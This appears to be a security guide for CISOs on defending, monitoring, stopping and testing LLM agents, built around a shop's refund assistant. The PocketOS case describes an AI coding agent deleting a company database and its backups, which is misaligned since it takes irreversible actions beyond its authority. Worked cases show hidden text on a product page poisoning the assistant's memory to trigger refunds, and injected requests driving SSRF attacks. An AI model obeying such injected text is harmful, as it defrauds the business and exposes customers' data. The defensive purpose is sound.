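| Map and reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about one document |
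| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the results that the second model hands over |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, which then processes the untrusted data | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The code deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Distort the query |

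Several of these designs protect against malicious data that the agent looks up, but not against the person making the request. This suits an employee's email assistant, because the employee gains nothing by attacking it. At the shop, however, the request comes from a stranger. An injection in the customer's email would reach the model before it made its plan, so planning first would not help.

One of the paper's case studies, a furniture retailer's support chatbot, is closer to the shop's situation. The chatbot uses a list of permitted requests, removes the customer's wording before the model writes its answer, and requires the customer to log in before actions such as returns. The case study treats the document store as fairly safe because it contains no product reviews. The shop cannot assume its own documents are as safe, since outside sellers write its product pages.

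The shop could combine these ideas. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with two fields, an order number and one of five reasons. Ordinary code checks the order and decides on the refund. A second call to the model then writes the reply from the form and the decision, without seeing the email. An injection could make the first model enter "arrived broken" for a kettle that works, but a customer could get the same result by lying. However, the reply cannot address anything the form leaves out, such as a second question in the same email.

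### What these designs cost in completed tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these drawbacks but don't measure them. Costa and colleagues measured them for FIDES, a system that gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trustworthy and one for who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result carries the restrictions of all of them. If one document is open to Ana and Ben and another to Ben and Carl, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before each important tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. For example, it might refuse to send an email to an outside address if the model has read anything untrusted.

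Applied simply, this would make an agent nearly useless, because a single web page in the prompt would block most of its tools. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without the contents entering its prompt. If the main model needs information from a variable, a second model, which has no tools, reads the variable and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

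The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the set. With the policy checks switched off, injections succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so separating the models did not provide the protection by itself.

With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent because of the extra steps. With the checks on, it completed 8% more than the basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. That comparison only makes sense if the basic agent had to obey the same policies. The comparison suggests that a company loses less by designing an agent around its limits than by adding limits to an ordinary agent later. None of these figures measures the full loss from replacing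 an unrestricted agent with a restricted one, and both models are now old. The better result with o1 is some reason to expect a smaller loss with current models, though two models are not much evidence.

Some tasks remain difficult however good the model is. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that one fixed series of actions can complete, whatever the data contains, from tasks in which the agent must read the data to know what to do. "Send today's calendar to my manager" is an example of the first kind. "Do everything on my to-do list" is an example of the second, because the list consists of instructions, and their form doesn't show whether the owner or an attacker wrote them.

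An agent with a memory also needs labels on the data it stores. *SPA* (2026) keeps them there, so a note labeled untrusted still has that label when a later request uses it. It also requires a complete plan before any tool runs. In its tests, strong enforcement reduced how much the agent could do.

### The Agent Control Standard

A company with twenty AI applications may have twenty different ways of checking tool calls. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to provide a common method. Version 0.1.0 appeared on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), a post from Pillar, a security vendor that contributed to the standard. Staff of Zenity, another vendor, were coordinating the work at its launch. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

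ACS defines hooks, points where an application pauses and sends a separate program, the Guardian, details of what it is about to do. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, the documentation of a related specification, gives the example of a personal assistant that reads a security alert and decides to text its owner. The assistant pauses after the model has chosen the phone number and wording, but before the message is sent. The Guardian receives both, along with the model's stated reason and details of the session.

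The Guardian can give five verdicts: allow, deny, modify the request, ask a person, or defer the decision. Version 0.1.0 is unclear about what the application should do after a deferral. Applications that follow the standard must have hooks for the start and end of a session, an incoming message or other trigger, a tool call, its result, and the agent's response. Hooks for reading documents, saving to memory, and starting helper agents are only recommended. The application must also keep a log in which each entry depends mathematically on the one before, so later changes can be detected. Optional parts add an inventory of the agent's components, records of where data came from, and more detailed logs.

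The Agent Control Standard (ACS) specifies where a company can apply its rules, but not what the rules should be. Two applications can both conform even if one caps refunds at 100 euros and the other has no cap. The standard's launch announcement listed agent identity and short-lived credentials as work in progress.

A CISO also needs to know what happens if the Guardian does not respond. By default, the application goes ahead and records that it did so. This is reasonable for looking up an opening time but dangerous for a refund, so the shop should set the refund tool to refuse instead. Customers would then have to wait for refunds whenever the Guardian was down.

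Such details are easy to get wrong. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) added the first three programs connecting real agents to ACS to the project's public code. A reviewer found that two of them treated any verdict they did not recognise as permission to proceed. All three also sent messages in a format that broke the standard, but they passed their tests because the Guardian used for testing had the same mistake. The contributor corrected both problems within days. The reviewer added that a "deny" after a tool call cannot undo it, so only checks before an action can prevent harm.

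A Guardian also depends on what the application reports. The security company Gen found that it could block an action on one agent platform but could not see the same action on another, because that platform did not report it. Before relying on a product that supports ACS, a CISO should ask which hooks each application has and which ACS the seller means, since Microsoft publishes a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

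### The case for assuming that the model will be fooled

Steve Wilson of OWASP recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and controlling what it can access and do. The argument runs as follows:

1. An LLM that reads untrusted text will sometimes follow instructions in it.
2. No screen catches all such text, and an attacker can keep trying.
3. A model affects the world only through the code that carries out its tool calls, sends its replies and saves its notes.
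4. That code can decide from records and fixed rules, which the wording of an email does not change.
5. The company can therefore set a maximum loss without knowing which attack will come.

Companies should therefore give an application only the access they could tolerate an attacker having or, as David C advises, not use an LLM for the task.

The first premise describes today's models, and better ones may weaken it. The conclusion would still largely hold because models also misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls when nobody is attacking them, as Costa and colleagues point out. A refund cap limits the loss from these mistakes as well as from attacks. The fourth premise is easier to challenge, because code has faults too, as the ACS connecting programs did, and a rule may contain a mistake that nobody notices. But programmers can find such a fault, correct it and test the correction,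 which David C argues is not possible for prompt injection itself.

Limits can remove some of what makes agents valuable, a worry reflected in the title of Townsend (2026), *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*. How much they remove depends on the job. A support assistant needs perhaps five actions, and limits can even give it more freedom. With a cap in place, the shop can let it pay 95 of the day's 100 refunds immediately, whereas otherwise an employee might have to read them all. Limits take away much more of the value of an agent that writes software. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for such an agent, it may read only a formal description of the available functions, not outside documentation or example code. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer any reliable guarantees with current kinds of model. A company that wants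 one has to accept more risk or keep it away from valuable data and systems.

Human approval is too weak to depend on, but limiting what the application can do still contains the losses when approval fails. In the narrow version of the assistant, an employee who approved everything would raise the largest possible loss only from 105 euros to 905, because the code still blocks payments above what the customer spent. Approval becomes dangerous when it is the only limit, as it would be if an employee could release any amount to any card.

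The hardest objection to answer is that an assistant can cause harm through actions it is permitted to take. For example, a 40-euro refund for an undamaged kettle passes every check. The shop already accepts some such losses from customers who lie to its human staff, and the cap keeps each one small, but an assistant may be easier to deceive and is available all night. The shop can ask for a photograph or require the return of the goods after a customer's second claim.

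Replies are harder to limit because the assistant has to write to customers, and an injected instruction could make it send them to a fraudulent payment page. Code can remove links to other websites and use fixed wording for anything about payments, but it cannot check whether an ordinary sentence is true, so the assistant could still promise a customer 60 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30.

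## Monitoring, investigating and stopping a running application

Limits cap what the shop can lose, but they do not show when it is losing money, because a wrongful refund within the cap looks like any other. Somebody has to notice the pattern, find the cause and stop the losses.

Monitoring means continuously collecting and reviewing records of what an application does. Detection means judging that something in those records is an incident, an event that harms or threatens to harm the company or its customers. Investigation establishes what happened, why, and how far it spread. Containment stops the harm from continuing or spreading while the fault is still there.

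### What differs for an AI application

Security teams traditionally monitor network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs. An AI application can fail while all of these look normal. Microsoft's guidance *Incident response for AI* lists other signals to collect, such as unusual outputs, a rise in user complaints, or a change in behaviour after an update. A company that collects none of them may first hear of an incident from its customers or on social media.

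Detection is harder because the harmful step can look like normal use. In *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026), Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte in Italy point out that if an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records it as another successful request. Among other remedies, they suggest learning what normal use looks like and raising an alarm at departures from it, such as an odd sequence of tool calls or a series of refusals followed by a success. These alarms have the same problem with false positives as screens.

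An investigator can usually reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the input. But a model may respond differently to the same prompt, because the software around it normally picks each token partly at random. The cause of a fault may also lie outside the request that did the damage, such as in a document the application read hours earlier.

Containment traditionally means disconnecting a computer or disabling an account. An assistant that answers all of a shop's email is harder to disconnect, because customers are waiting for its replies.

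### What to log

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, lists records to keep in two documents, CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) and CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). Together with the minimum that Meghnagi and colleagues recommend, they give roughly this list:

| Record | What it settles after a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
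| Time, and a trace number shared by every step of a request | The order of events, and which records belong together |
| Identity of the agent and of the customer | Whether the assistant, an employee or the website paid |
| Full prompt and raw output | What the model received and returned |
| Retrieved documents and memory notes | Which text came from outside |
| Tool calls with their parameters and results | Which order, what amount, and what the code did |
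| Screen alarms and refused tool calls | Whether someone had tried before |
| Human approvals and overrides | Whether an employee allowed or changed the action |
| Versions of the model and system instructions | Whether a recent change could be to blame |

The log has to preserve documents as they were when the model read them. A link to a product page is not enough, because the seller can edit the page later. CoSAI also recommends keeping the model's reasoning where the provider makes it available. The reasoning can give an investigator a lead, but it is also generated by the model and may not accurately explain why the model acted.

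Many companies lack the second record in the table. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a report by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks on cloud security and software development. Of the organisations surveyed, 40% had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. In addition, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities, which makes it hard to tell the engineers' actions from the agents' in the logs.

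Full logs are themselves a risk, because the shop's logs would hold every complaint, address and photograph that customers send. Microsoft warns that privacy settings that retain little data also leave investigators little to examine, and advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues propose keeping the logs but protecting them as sensitive data, with restricted access, masking where possible and a fixed deletion date.

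If the shop deletes logs after 14 days and discovers an attack that began three weeks ago, it has lost the records of the attack's first week. It could keep the full text for 90 days and after that only the tool calls, identities and versions. CoSAI notes that some session logs may count as legal records, so the company's lawyers may have to approve the deletion schedule.

Storage costs depend on volume. If each email produces 100 kilobytes of prompts and outputs, the shop's 2,000 emails a day take up about 73 gigabytes a year, which costs little to keep. A company with 1,000,000 requests of that size a day would collect more than 36 terabytes a year. Much of this text is repeated because every prompt includes the same instructions and returns policy, so the log can store each version once and refer to it by number.

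### One wrongful refund, from alarm to cause

At 09:10, a signed-in customer asks the shop's assistant which descaler suits a kettle bought last week. The assistant reads an outside seller's product page, which contains a hidden sentence claiming that the maker has recalled the kettle and owners are due a refund. The model answers the question correctly, but the code saves the note "kettle recalled, refund due" to memory.

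At 15:40, the same customer asks when another parcel will arrive. The note enters the prompt, the model requests a 40-euro refund for the kettle, and every check passes. By 17:05, the shop has refunded eleven of these kettles, up from one or two on a normal day. A rule that counts refunds by product raises an alarm, and the security analyst on duty has only that count to start from.

1. The analyst sets the refund tool to require an employee's approval. Microsoft advises containing the harm first and investigating in parallel. The analyst then copies the logs, the document store and the memory, because CoSAI warns that containment can destroy evidence.
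2. The analyst picks one of the eleven refunds. The refund service recorded the assistant's identity and a trace number, which rules out an employee or the website.
3. The trace number leads to the 15:40 message, which only asks about a parcel. No screen flagged it, and neither the model nor the instructions had changed for weeks. With nothing but the message and the reply, an investigator would probably put the refund down to a random error.
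4. The full prompt contains the note about a recall, and the note carries the trace number of the 09:10 session.
5. The log of that session contains the product page, including the hidden sentence. The shop's own records show no recall.
6. The analyst searches for every session that read this version of the page and finds 64, of which 31 saved a similar note. Eleven notes have led to refunds, worth 440 euros. The other twenty could have cost another 800.

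The analyst removes the page and all 31 notes. If the analyst had deleted only the page, twenty refunds would still have gone out when those customers next wrote.

The investigation also has to cover what the attacker could have reached. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest listing the documents the session could retrieve, the tools it could call and the systems that trusted its output. At the shop, each session had access to only one customer's orders, so this list is short.

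*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework from the research organisation GovAI, divides the causes of incidents into contextual causes (such as prompt injection), cognitive causes (such as a misunderstood request) and causes in the system itself. Under this framework, the product page would be a contextual cause. But the shop's system also contributed, because its memory stored an outside seller's claim as though it were a fact from the shop. Unless the AI team labels notes by source, a claim from another page can be stored the same way.

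### Checking the cause and the repair

Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, Meghnagi and colleagues rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs. Investigators can still test an explanation by re-running the prompt, provided they replace the refund tool with a dummy that pays nothing. For example, the model might request the refund in six out of ten runs with the note and in none out of ten without it. That difference would be very unlikely if the note had no effect.

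Rarer faults take more runs to rule out. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten runs have a 60% chance of missing a fault that appears 5% of the time, and the team needs 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. For a fault that appears 1% of the time, the team needs 299. Microsoft therefore recommends a period of closer monitoring under varied conditions after each repair. The company works in three stages. It reduces the active harm within an hour, looks for related cases over the next 24 hours, and then corrects the underlying fault.

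Investigators increasingly use AI to read the logs, which brings two problems. The model may refuse to analyse an attack because its safety training leads it to treat the text as a harmful request, according to Meghnagi and colleagues. It may also follow the attacker's instructions contained in the log. CoSAI suggests running these AI tools in an isolated environment.

### Five tiers of intervention

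CoSAI's responsibility framework requires that a person be able to intervene immediately in the operation of any autonomous agent. Its example has five tiers, each with a trigger, a response time and someone authorised to act. This report adds the cases at the shop.

| Tier | Trigger | Response time | Authority | Possible case at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Soft guidance | Minor threshold breach | No fixed time | Automated | Code corrects a reply that misstates the returns period |
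| 2. Active redirect | Approaching a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff | An operator moves a customer near the refund cap to an employee |
| 3. Pause and review | Policy breach | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff | Refunds wait while someone examines a sudden rise |
| 4. Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander, who leads the response | The assistant is sending out other customers' addresses |
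| 5. Emergency shutdown | "Existential risk" | Immediate | CISO or executive | An intruder is copying the customer database through the assistant |

The table does not define "existential risk". For a company, a sensible reading is a threat to its survival.

The upper tiers require a halt faster than people can act. An incident commander who is asleep cannot stop an application within ten seconds, and a CISO may be on a plane. Companies can meet such times only by deciding in advance which conditions trigger a halt and having code carry it out. The commander or CISO then decides when to restart. For cases that code cannot recognise, the CISO should authorise the analyst on duty to switch the application off without asking for approval. Microsoft's reasoning supports this, since a late escalation can do far more harm than an unnecessary one.

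How often a company should test its overrides depends on the agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from L0 to L5. CoSAI asks for no override tests at L0 and L1, where a person starts every action. At L2 and L3, where people approve plans or actively supervise, it asks for a test every quarter with written results. At L4 and L5, it asks for a test of the kill switch monthly or after each deployment, and for tests of the escalation procedure across all five tiers. The shop's assistant pays small refunds on its own and leaves only exceptions to staff, which matches L4. If the AI team releases a new version every week, testing the kill switch after each release is safer than testing it monthly, because any release could break it.

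### What "stop" can mean

A company can stop part of an application or all of it:

| Action | What stops at the shop | What continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | Refunds | Replies and order lookups | Harm through other tools continues |
| Revoke the assistant's credentials | Refunds and order lookups | General replies | Tokens already issued may work until they expire |
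| Return to an earlier version | Faults introduced by a recent change | The whole service | Bad documents and memory notes remain |
| Switch the service off | Everything the assistant does | Staff answering by hand | Customers wait |

The AI team has to build the first option in advance. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, being able to cut an agent off from one connector within minutes, without reinstalling the application, lets a team contain a problem precisely instead of causing an outage. CoSAI adds measures for particular designs, such as quarantining a document source or clearing an agent's memory. Those measures would have worked against the false recall, but returning to an earlier version would not have.

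After its credential is revoked, the assistant could keep paying refunds for up to fifteen minutes, the lifetime of the shop's tokens, unless the refund service checks with the identity service before each refund. Revoking the credential also stops any other programs that share it. Pogorelec lists such undocumented dependencies among the things that complicate incidents.

Whichever option the shop chooses, the stop must act on the code that carries out tool calls, because an instruction to the model is only more text in the prompt and the model may not follow it. The code must also cancel queued refunds, or they will go out after the assistant is turned off.

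### How quickly companies can stop

ISACA (2026), an association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, asked more than 3,400 professionals worldwide how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Most (56%) did not know, 32% believed it would take no more than 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Among the 681 European respondents, 59% did not know, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

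ISACA, which sells training and certificates in AI security, ran the poll itself. The answers also measure what respondents know rather than how long a halt takes, and an auditor may not know about a switch that the operations team uses every month. More worrying, ISACA's commentary reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Many of the 32% who expect to halt a system within an hour must therefore be guessing.

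The best-known recent figure for detection and response together is 15 hours. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Trellix of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They estimated that it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and eight more to respond. Insider incidents involve anyone or anything with legitimate access, and AI and other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of them, so the estimate covers much more than AI applications. However, 79% of the CISOs said that AI makes such investigations slower and more complicated. Legal and privacy limits on monitoring were the most common obstacle to detection, named by 46%.

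Suppose a fault makes the shop's assistant pay ten wrongful 40-euro refunds a minute, a total of 400 euros. With no limit on refunds, the shop loses 24,000 euros an hour, and the 250,000 euros in its payment account are gone in under ten and a half hours, well before the average company in the Trellix survey would have finished responding. With the daily limit of 5,000 euros, automatic payments stop after twelve and a half minutes. If the response takes 15 hours, the shop loses 5,000 euros, or 10,000 if the response runs past midnight and the limit resets.

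### When a stop switch is too slow or too costly

Some harm is done before anyone can react. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command erased the backups held with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who says the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to PC Gamer, the story ended well thanks to the cloud provider, Railway.

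Even a halt within CoSAI's ten seconds would have come too late. A credential without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss, and backups in a separate account would have shortened the outage.

Staff may also leave a switch unused because stopping the application creates too much work. If an employee needs four minutes per email, answering the shop's 2,000 daily emails by hand takes 133 hours, or about 17 people working full days. With one unexplained alarm at 17:05, a manager will be tempted to wait. Disabling only the refund tool adds a little over three hours of staff work a day. The analyst can make that decision at once and reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false.

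The authority to stop an AI system may be missing more often than the technology. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 recorded AI incidents and found that the system was stopped in 241 of them. Built-in kill switches were the least common of the five ways this happened. In another 632 incidents, a way to stop the system could have existed but did not. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. Many of the gaps in authority may concern courts and regulators, and incidents that a switch ended early are less likely to enter a public record, so the figures do not show how well switches work inside companies. They do suggest that a CISO should ask who has the authority to use a kill switch, as well as whether there is one.

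Without a kill switch, a company cannot stop a fault in an agent that goes on for hours, like the false recall. The switch helps only if there is time between the model's decision and the point when nobody can undo the result, and a company can often create that time. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, with agencies in four other countries, supports this approach. TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, quotes its advice on "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

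The shop could hold every refund for 24 hours before paying it. Customers would hardly notice, since card refunds often take days anyway, and the analyst could have cancelled all eleven kettle refunds before the shop lost any money. The hold is also longer than the 15-hour average in the Trellix survey, although some cases may take longer than that.

Replies are different because customers expect them quickly. Once an email containing another customer's address has gone out, switching off the assistant cannot bring it back. To prevent that kind of harm, the shop has to rely on the output filter and on the rule that each session can read only one customer's records.

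## What counts as a security test of an AI application

The AI team's confidence is weak evidence that the shop's refund cap, output filter and stop switch work. A passed test can also be weak evidence, as it was for the first programs that connected agents to ACS.

A security test is an attempt to break a stated security claim under stated conditions, with a recorded result. The claim must make clear what would count as a failure. For example, one unapproved refund of 101 euros would disprove the claim "No customer can get more than 100 euros a month in refunds without an employee's approval", whereas "The assistant is secure" is too vague to test. The conditions include the versions of the model and instructions, the tools and screens in use, and what the attacker can do. The record must include failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that someone else can check it.

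A security test does not have to involve the model. An engineer who sends the refund service a request for 101 euros is running a security test, even though it takes a second and needs no clever wording.

### Evaluations, reviews and demonstrations

Companies use the word "testing" for several other activities:

| Activity | Question | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Quality evaluation | Does the assistant do its job well? | How many of 500 past emails does it answer correctly? |
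| Safety evaluation | Could its answers hurt someone? | Does it give dangerous advice about descaling chemicals? |
| Compliance review | Does the company meet a rule or standard? | Is there an approved policy on automatic refunds? |
| Demonstration | Can the product work? | A vendor's screen blocks an injection that the vendor chose |
| Security test | Can someone who tries make a security claim false? | Can a product page trigger a refund that nobody asked for? |

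OWASP's *AI security testing* separates conventional security testing, validation of the model's performance, and simulated attacks on the model. But it also treats performance validation as useful for security, because a lasting change in the model's answers may mean that someone has tampered with the model or its training data.

Safety and security overlap most in red teaming. The red teaming guide that OWASP announced covers toxic and biased output as well as data exposure and misuse of software interfaces. A company could therefore commission an AI red team and receive a report mostly about offensive language. The CISO should ask which security claims the team tried to disprove.

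A company can pass a compliance review without anyone attacking its AI application. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington research project by Jannawar, argues that two common standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, do not cover weaknesses specific to LLMs, such as prompt injection. That is slightly too strong, since ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its own risks, which can include prompt injection. But a certificate does not show that the company considered prompt injection or that its defences work.

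A public benchmark that consists of attacks on the bare model is a security test of that model with the benchmark's instructions and tools. It does not test the shop's assistant, which has different instructions, reads sellers' pages and can pay refunds. A model that scores badly may be harmless if the refund code is strict, and one that scores well may still have a tool that can look up any customer's order. Benchmark scores and the robustness figures that model providers publish are useful for choosing between models, but they cannot replace a test of the finished application.

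Checking whether the assistant states the correct returns period is a quality evaluation, but it becomes a security test if the tester poses as a customer and tries to talk the assistant into promising 60 days instead. A vendor's demonstration also becomes a security test if the buyer chooses the attacks and records every result.

### The OWASP AI Exchange and AI Testing Guide

OWASP publishes two guides that an AI team can use to plan its tests. The AI Exchange, which OWASP made a flagship project in March 2025, covers threats and protections and includes step-by-step test procedures. The AI Testing Guide is a catalogue of tests. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, an article from a security vendor. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project.

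OWASP's catalogue has 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. Some cover indirect prompt injection, supply-chain tampering and an agent's limits. Others cover biased content, hallucinations and explainability, which are usually matters of quality or safety. The CISO therefore needs to know which tests failed, because a result such as "28 of 32 tests passed" doesn't show whether the failures concern bias or attackers.

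### Tests at each stage of development

Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, from a training company, spreads the guide's tests from planning to operation. At the shop, the work could look like this:

| Stage | What people examine | Who does it | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Entry points, tools and possible damage | AI team and a security specialist | Diagrams and threat lists |
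| Models and data come in | Origin and contents of files | AI team | Signature checks and file scanners |
| Building | Code, outside components and tool-call checks | Developers | Code and dependency scanners, scripted requests |
| Before release | The complete assistant | AI team and a red team | Automated attack suites and human testers |
| After a change | Everything the change could affect | AI team | The same suites, with past attacks added |
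| Production | The live service | Security team and outside researchers | Scheduled attacks on test accounts, bug bounties |

Threat modelling, done at the design stage, means working out what attackers might want, where their text can enter and what it could reach. It produces the claims that later tests try to disprove, but it is not itself a test because nobody attacks anything yet. For an agent, OWASP recommends listing every tool, data source and outside input. The shop's list should include emails, attachments, delivery notes, product pages and memory, because the team will probably never test an input it leaves out.

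When a model arrives, an engineer checks its signature and scans the file, because some model formats can contain code that runs when the application loads them. The team can then compare the model's answers with a saved set. A carefully doctored model can still pass these checks, so its origin still matters. For documents, OWASP recommends adding test material through the access an attacker would realistically have. At the shop, that means the form sellers use to edit their pages.

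During development, scanners look for known flaws in the code and in the outside components it uses. Developers should also test the tool-call checks without the model, as OWASP advises, by sending prepared requests straight to the service. These requests could ask for a refund of 101 euros, a refund on someone else's order, two refunds at the same instant, or a refund with an expired token. Most of them get the same answer every time from the same code, so one run per version is enough. The simultaneous refunds need more runs because the result can depend on timing.

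Developers can test document search in the same way, by using one customer's credentials to search for another customer's file. OWASP counts the search as a failure if it returns the file, even if the model then does not use it.

Before release, the team attacks the complete assistant. An automated suite sends hundreds or thousands of known attacks and checks each result. Under OWASP's procedure for prompt injection, testers adapt the attacks to the application, because a generic list will not include attempts at refund fraud. Testers should send the attacks by the same route as real traffic, through the same screens, and also place them in documents that the application reads. They should also send ordinary requests, because an assistant that refused every refund would resist all refund fraud but be useless.

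A human red team can pursue one goal across several conversations and combine small weaknesses that a test suite checks separately. It can also test employees, for example by seeing whether they approve an urgent-sounding request without checking it properly. OWASP warns that a model's restrictions may hold in the first message and fail by the tenth, so single messages and long conversations need separate tests. Much of this work now involves AI. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites research by the industry body CREST, which found that 81% of providers of threat-led penetration tests, which imitate particular attackers, use AI beyond experiments, though with limited autonomy.

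Any change to the model, instructions or tools can invalidate earlier test results. The team should therefore repeat the attack suite after every change, even a one-word edit to the instructions. If the provider can update the model under the same name, the shop should either pin the version or run the suite on a schedule.

Testing continues in production because the application and the attackers' methods keep changing. The security team can test with dummy customers whose refunds go to the shop's own account. It can also run a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for the flaws they report. Monitoring real customers does not count as a test, but if an alarm reveals a new attack, the team can add it to the test suite and check every later version against it.

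### What HackerOne's surveys measured

HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, surveyed 303 security leaders in January and February 2026 and asked which of seven methods they use to test AI security. The list comes from Stephens, in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t*, an article that the founder of the security consultancy Haksec wrote for HackerOne. Not all seven are tests:

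| Method | Is it a security test? |
|---|---|
| AI red teaming | Yes, if it targets security claims |
| Automated adversarial testing | Yes |
| Model security scanning | Only a check for known flaws |
| Agent oversight and guardrails | No, these limit or screen the application at runtime |
| AI system monitoring | No |
| External AI-focused security testing | Yes, though it may be the same work as red teaming |
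| Bug bounty or crowdsourced testing | Yes, once researchers attack the application |

A company could therefore use three of the seven methods without anyone ever attacking its AI applications. Stephens recommends combining all seven because each has different blind spots. That is reasonable advice for a large company, but the number of methods a company uses is a poor measure of how well it tests.

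HackerOne (2026) reports that 94% of respondents had more AI systems than a year earlier, while 66% formally tested at least 61% of theirs. The company subtracts the second figure from the first and calls the result a 28-point "AI Security Gap". The difference is not a share of companies or of systems, because the first figure is the percentage of companies that added systems and the second is the percentage that test most of theirs. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor Stephens's article defines "formally tested", so a respondent might have counted a compliance review.

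The survey also cannot show how much testing helps. HackerOne found that companies testing at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an AI-related incident, and concludes that coverage reduces the likelihood of one. Stephens mentions a pattern in the opposite direction, in which companies using more testing methods reported more attacks and higher costs. This is probably because companies with more AI systems need more methods and have more to attack. The 16% difference may likewise be partly due to larger security budgets or simpler applications.

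An earlier survey, HackerOne's *The 15% Advantage* (2025), comes closer to showing how many companies test their AI systems by attacking them at all. Oxford Economics surveyed 400 CISOs in four countries in April and May 2025. One in three included AI systems in offensive testing, and another 52% intended to do so within a year. The survey mainly concerned crowdsourced testing, which HackerOne sells, and did not check whether the planned tests took place.

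### Ordinary web flaws behind a model

An AI team that concentrates on prompt injection may neglect older flaws in the software around the model. An attacker can exploit both by influencing the model so that it passes the attacker's input to a component with a conventional flaw. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, call this an "LLM-mediated web attack".

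In one reported case, a support chatbot disclosed customers' records because order numbers were predictable and the code did not check whether an order belonged to the person asking. Adding that check would have removed the flaw, which a better model would only have hidden.

For their experiment, they built a concert assistant with a tool that could fetch any web address. The server also had administrative functions that outsiders could not reach, but they accepted requests from the server itself without a login. The researchers tested whether messages to the assistant could make it use those functions. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. In April 2026, they made ten attempts at each of four goals with seven models:

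| Model | Find internal services | Read private records | Change data, with confirmation | Change data, without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

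The application had the same flaw in every row. A team that tested it only with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 might have declared it sound, then exposed the flaw by switching to a cheaper model. A conventional test from outside could also have missed it, because outsiders could not reach the administrative functions. A tester who gave the tool an internal address directly would have found the flaw on the first attempt, whichever model the application used.

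Stricter instructions, including a list of permitted addresses, stopped all the direct attempts. They worked less consistently against instructions hidden in a concert review. Successful attacks on GPT-oss fell from five out of ten to none, while those on Llama rose from six to ten. The researchers had also changed the hidden text for the stricter version, so the stricter instructions may not have caused the increase. The other five models resisted in both versions.

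Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian put the flaw there deliberately, so their results do not show how common it is. Reports from HackerOne's own platform give some sign that such flaws are being found more often. HackerOne (2026) counts 222% more valid reports of AI vulnerabilities than two years earlier, and 264% more for improper output handling, in which other software uses a model's output without checking it. Some of the increase must come from companies inviting researchers to examine more AI applications.

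### How much one pass proves

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. As with rare faults, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time will probably fail in a single test, but an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

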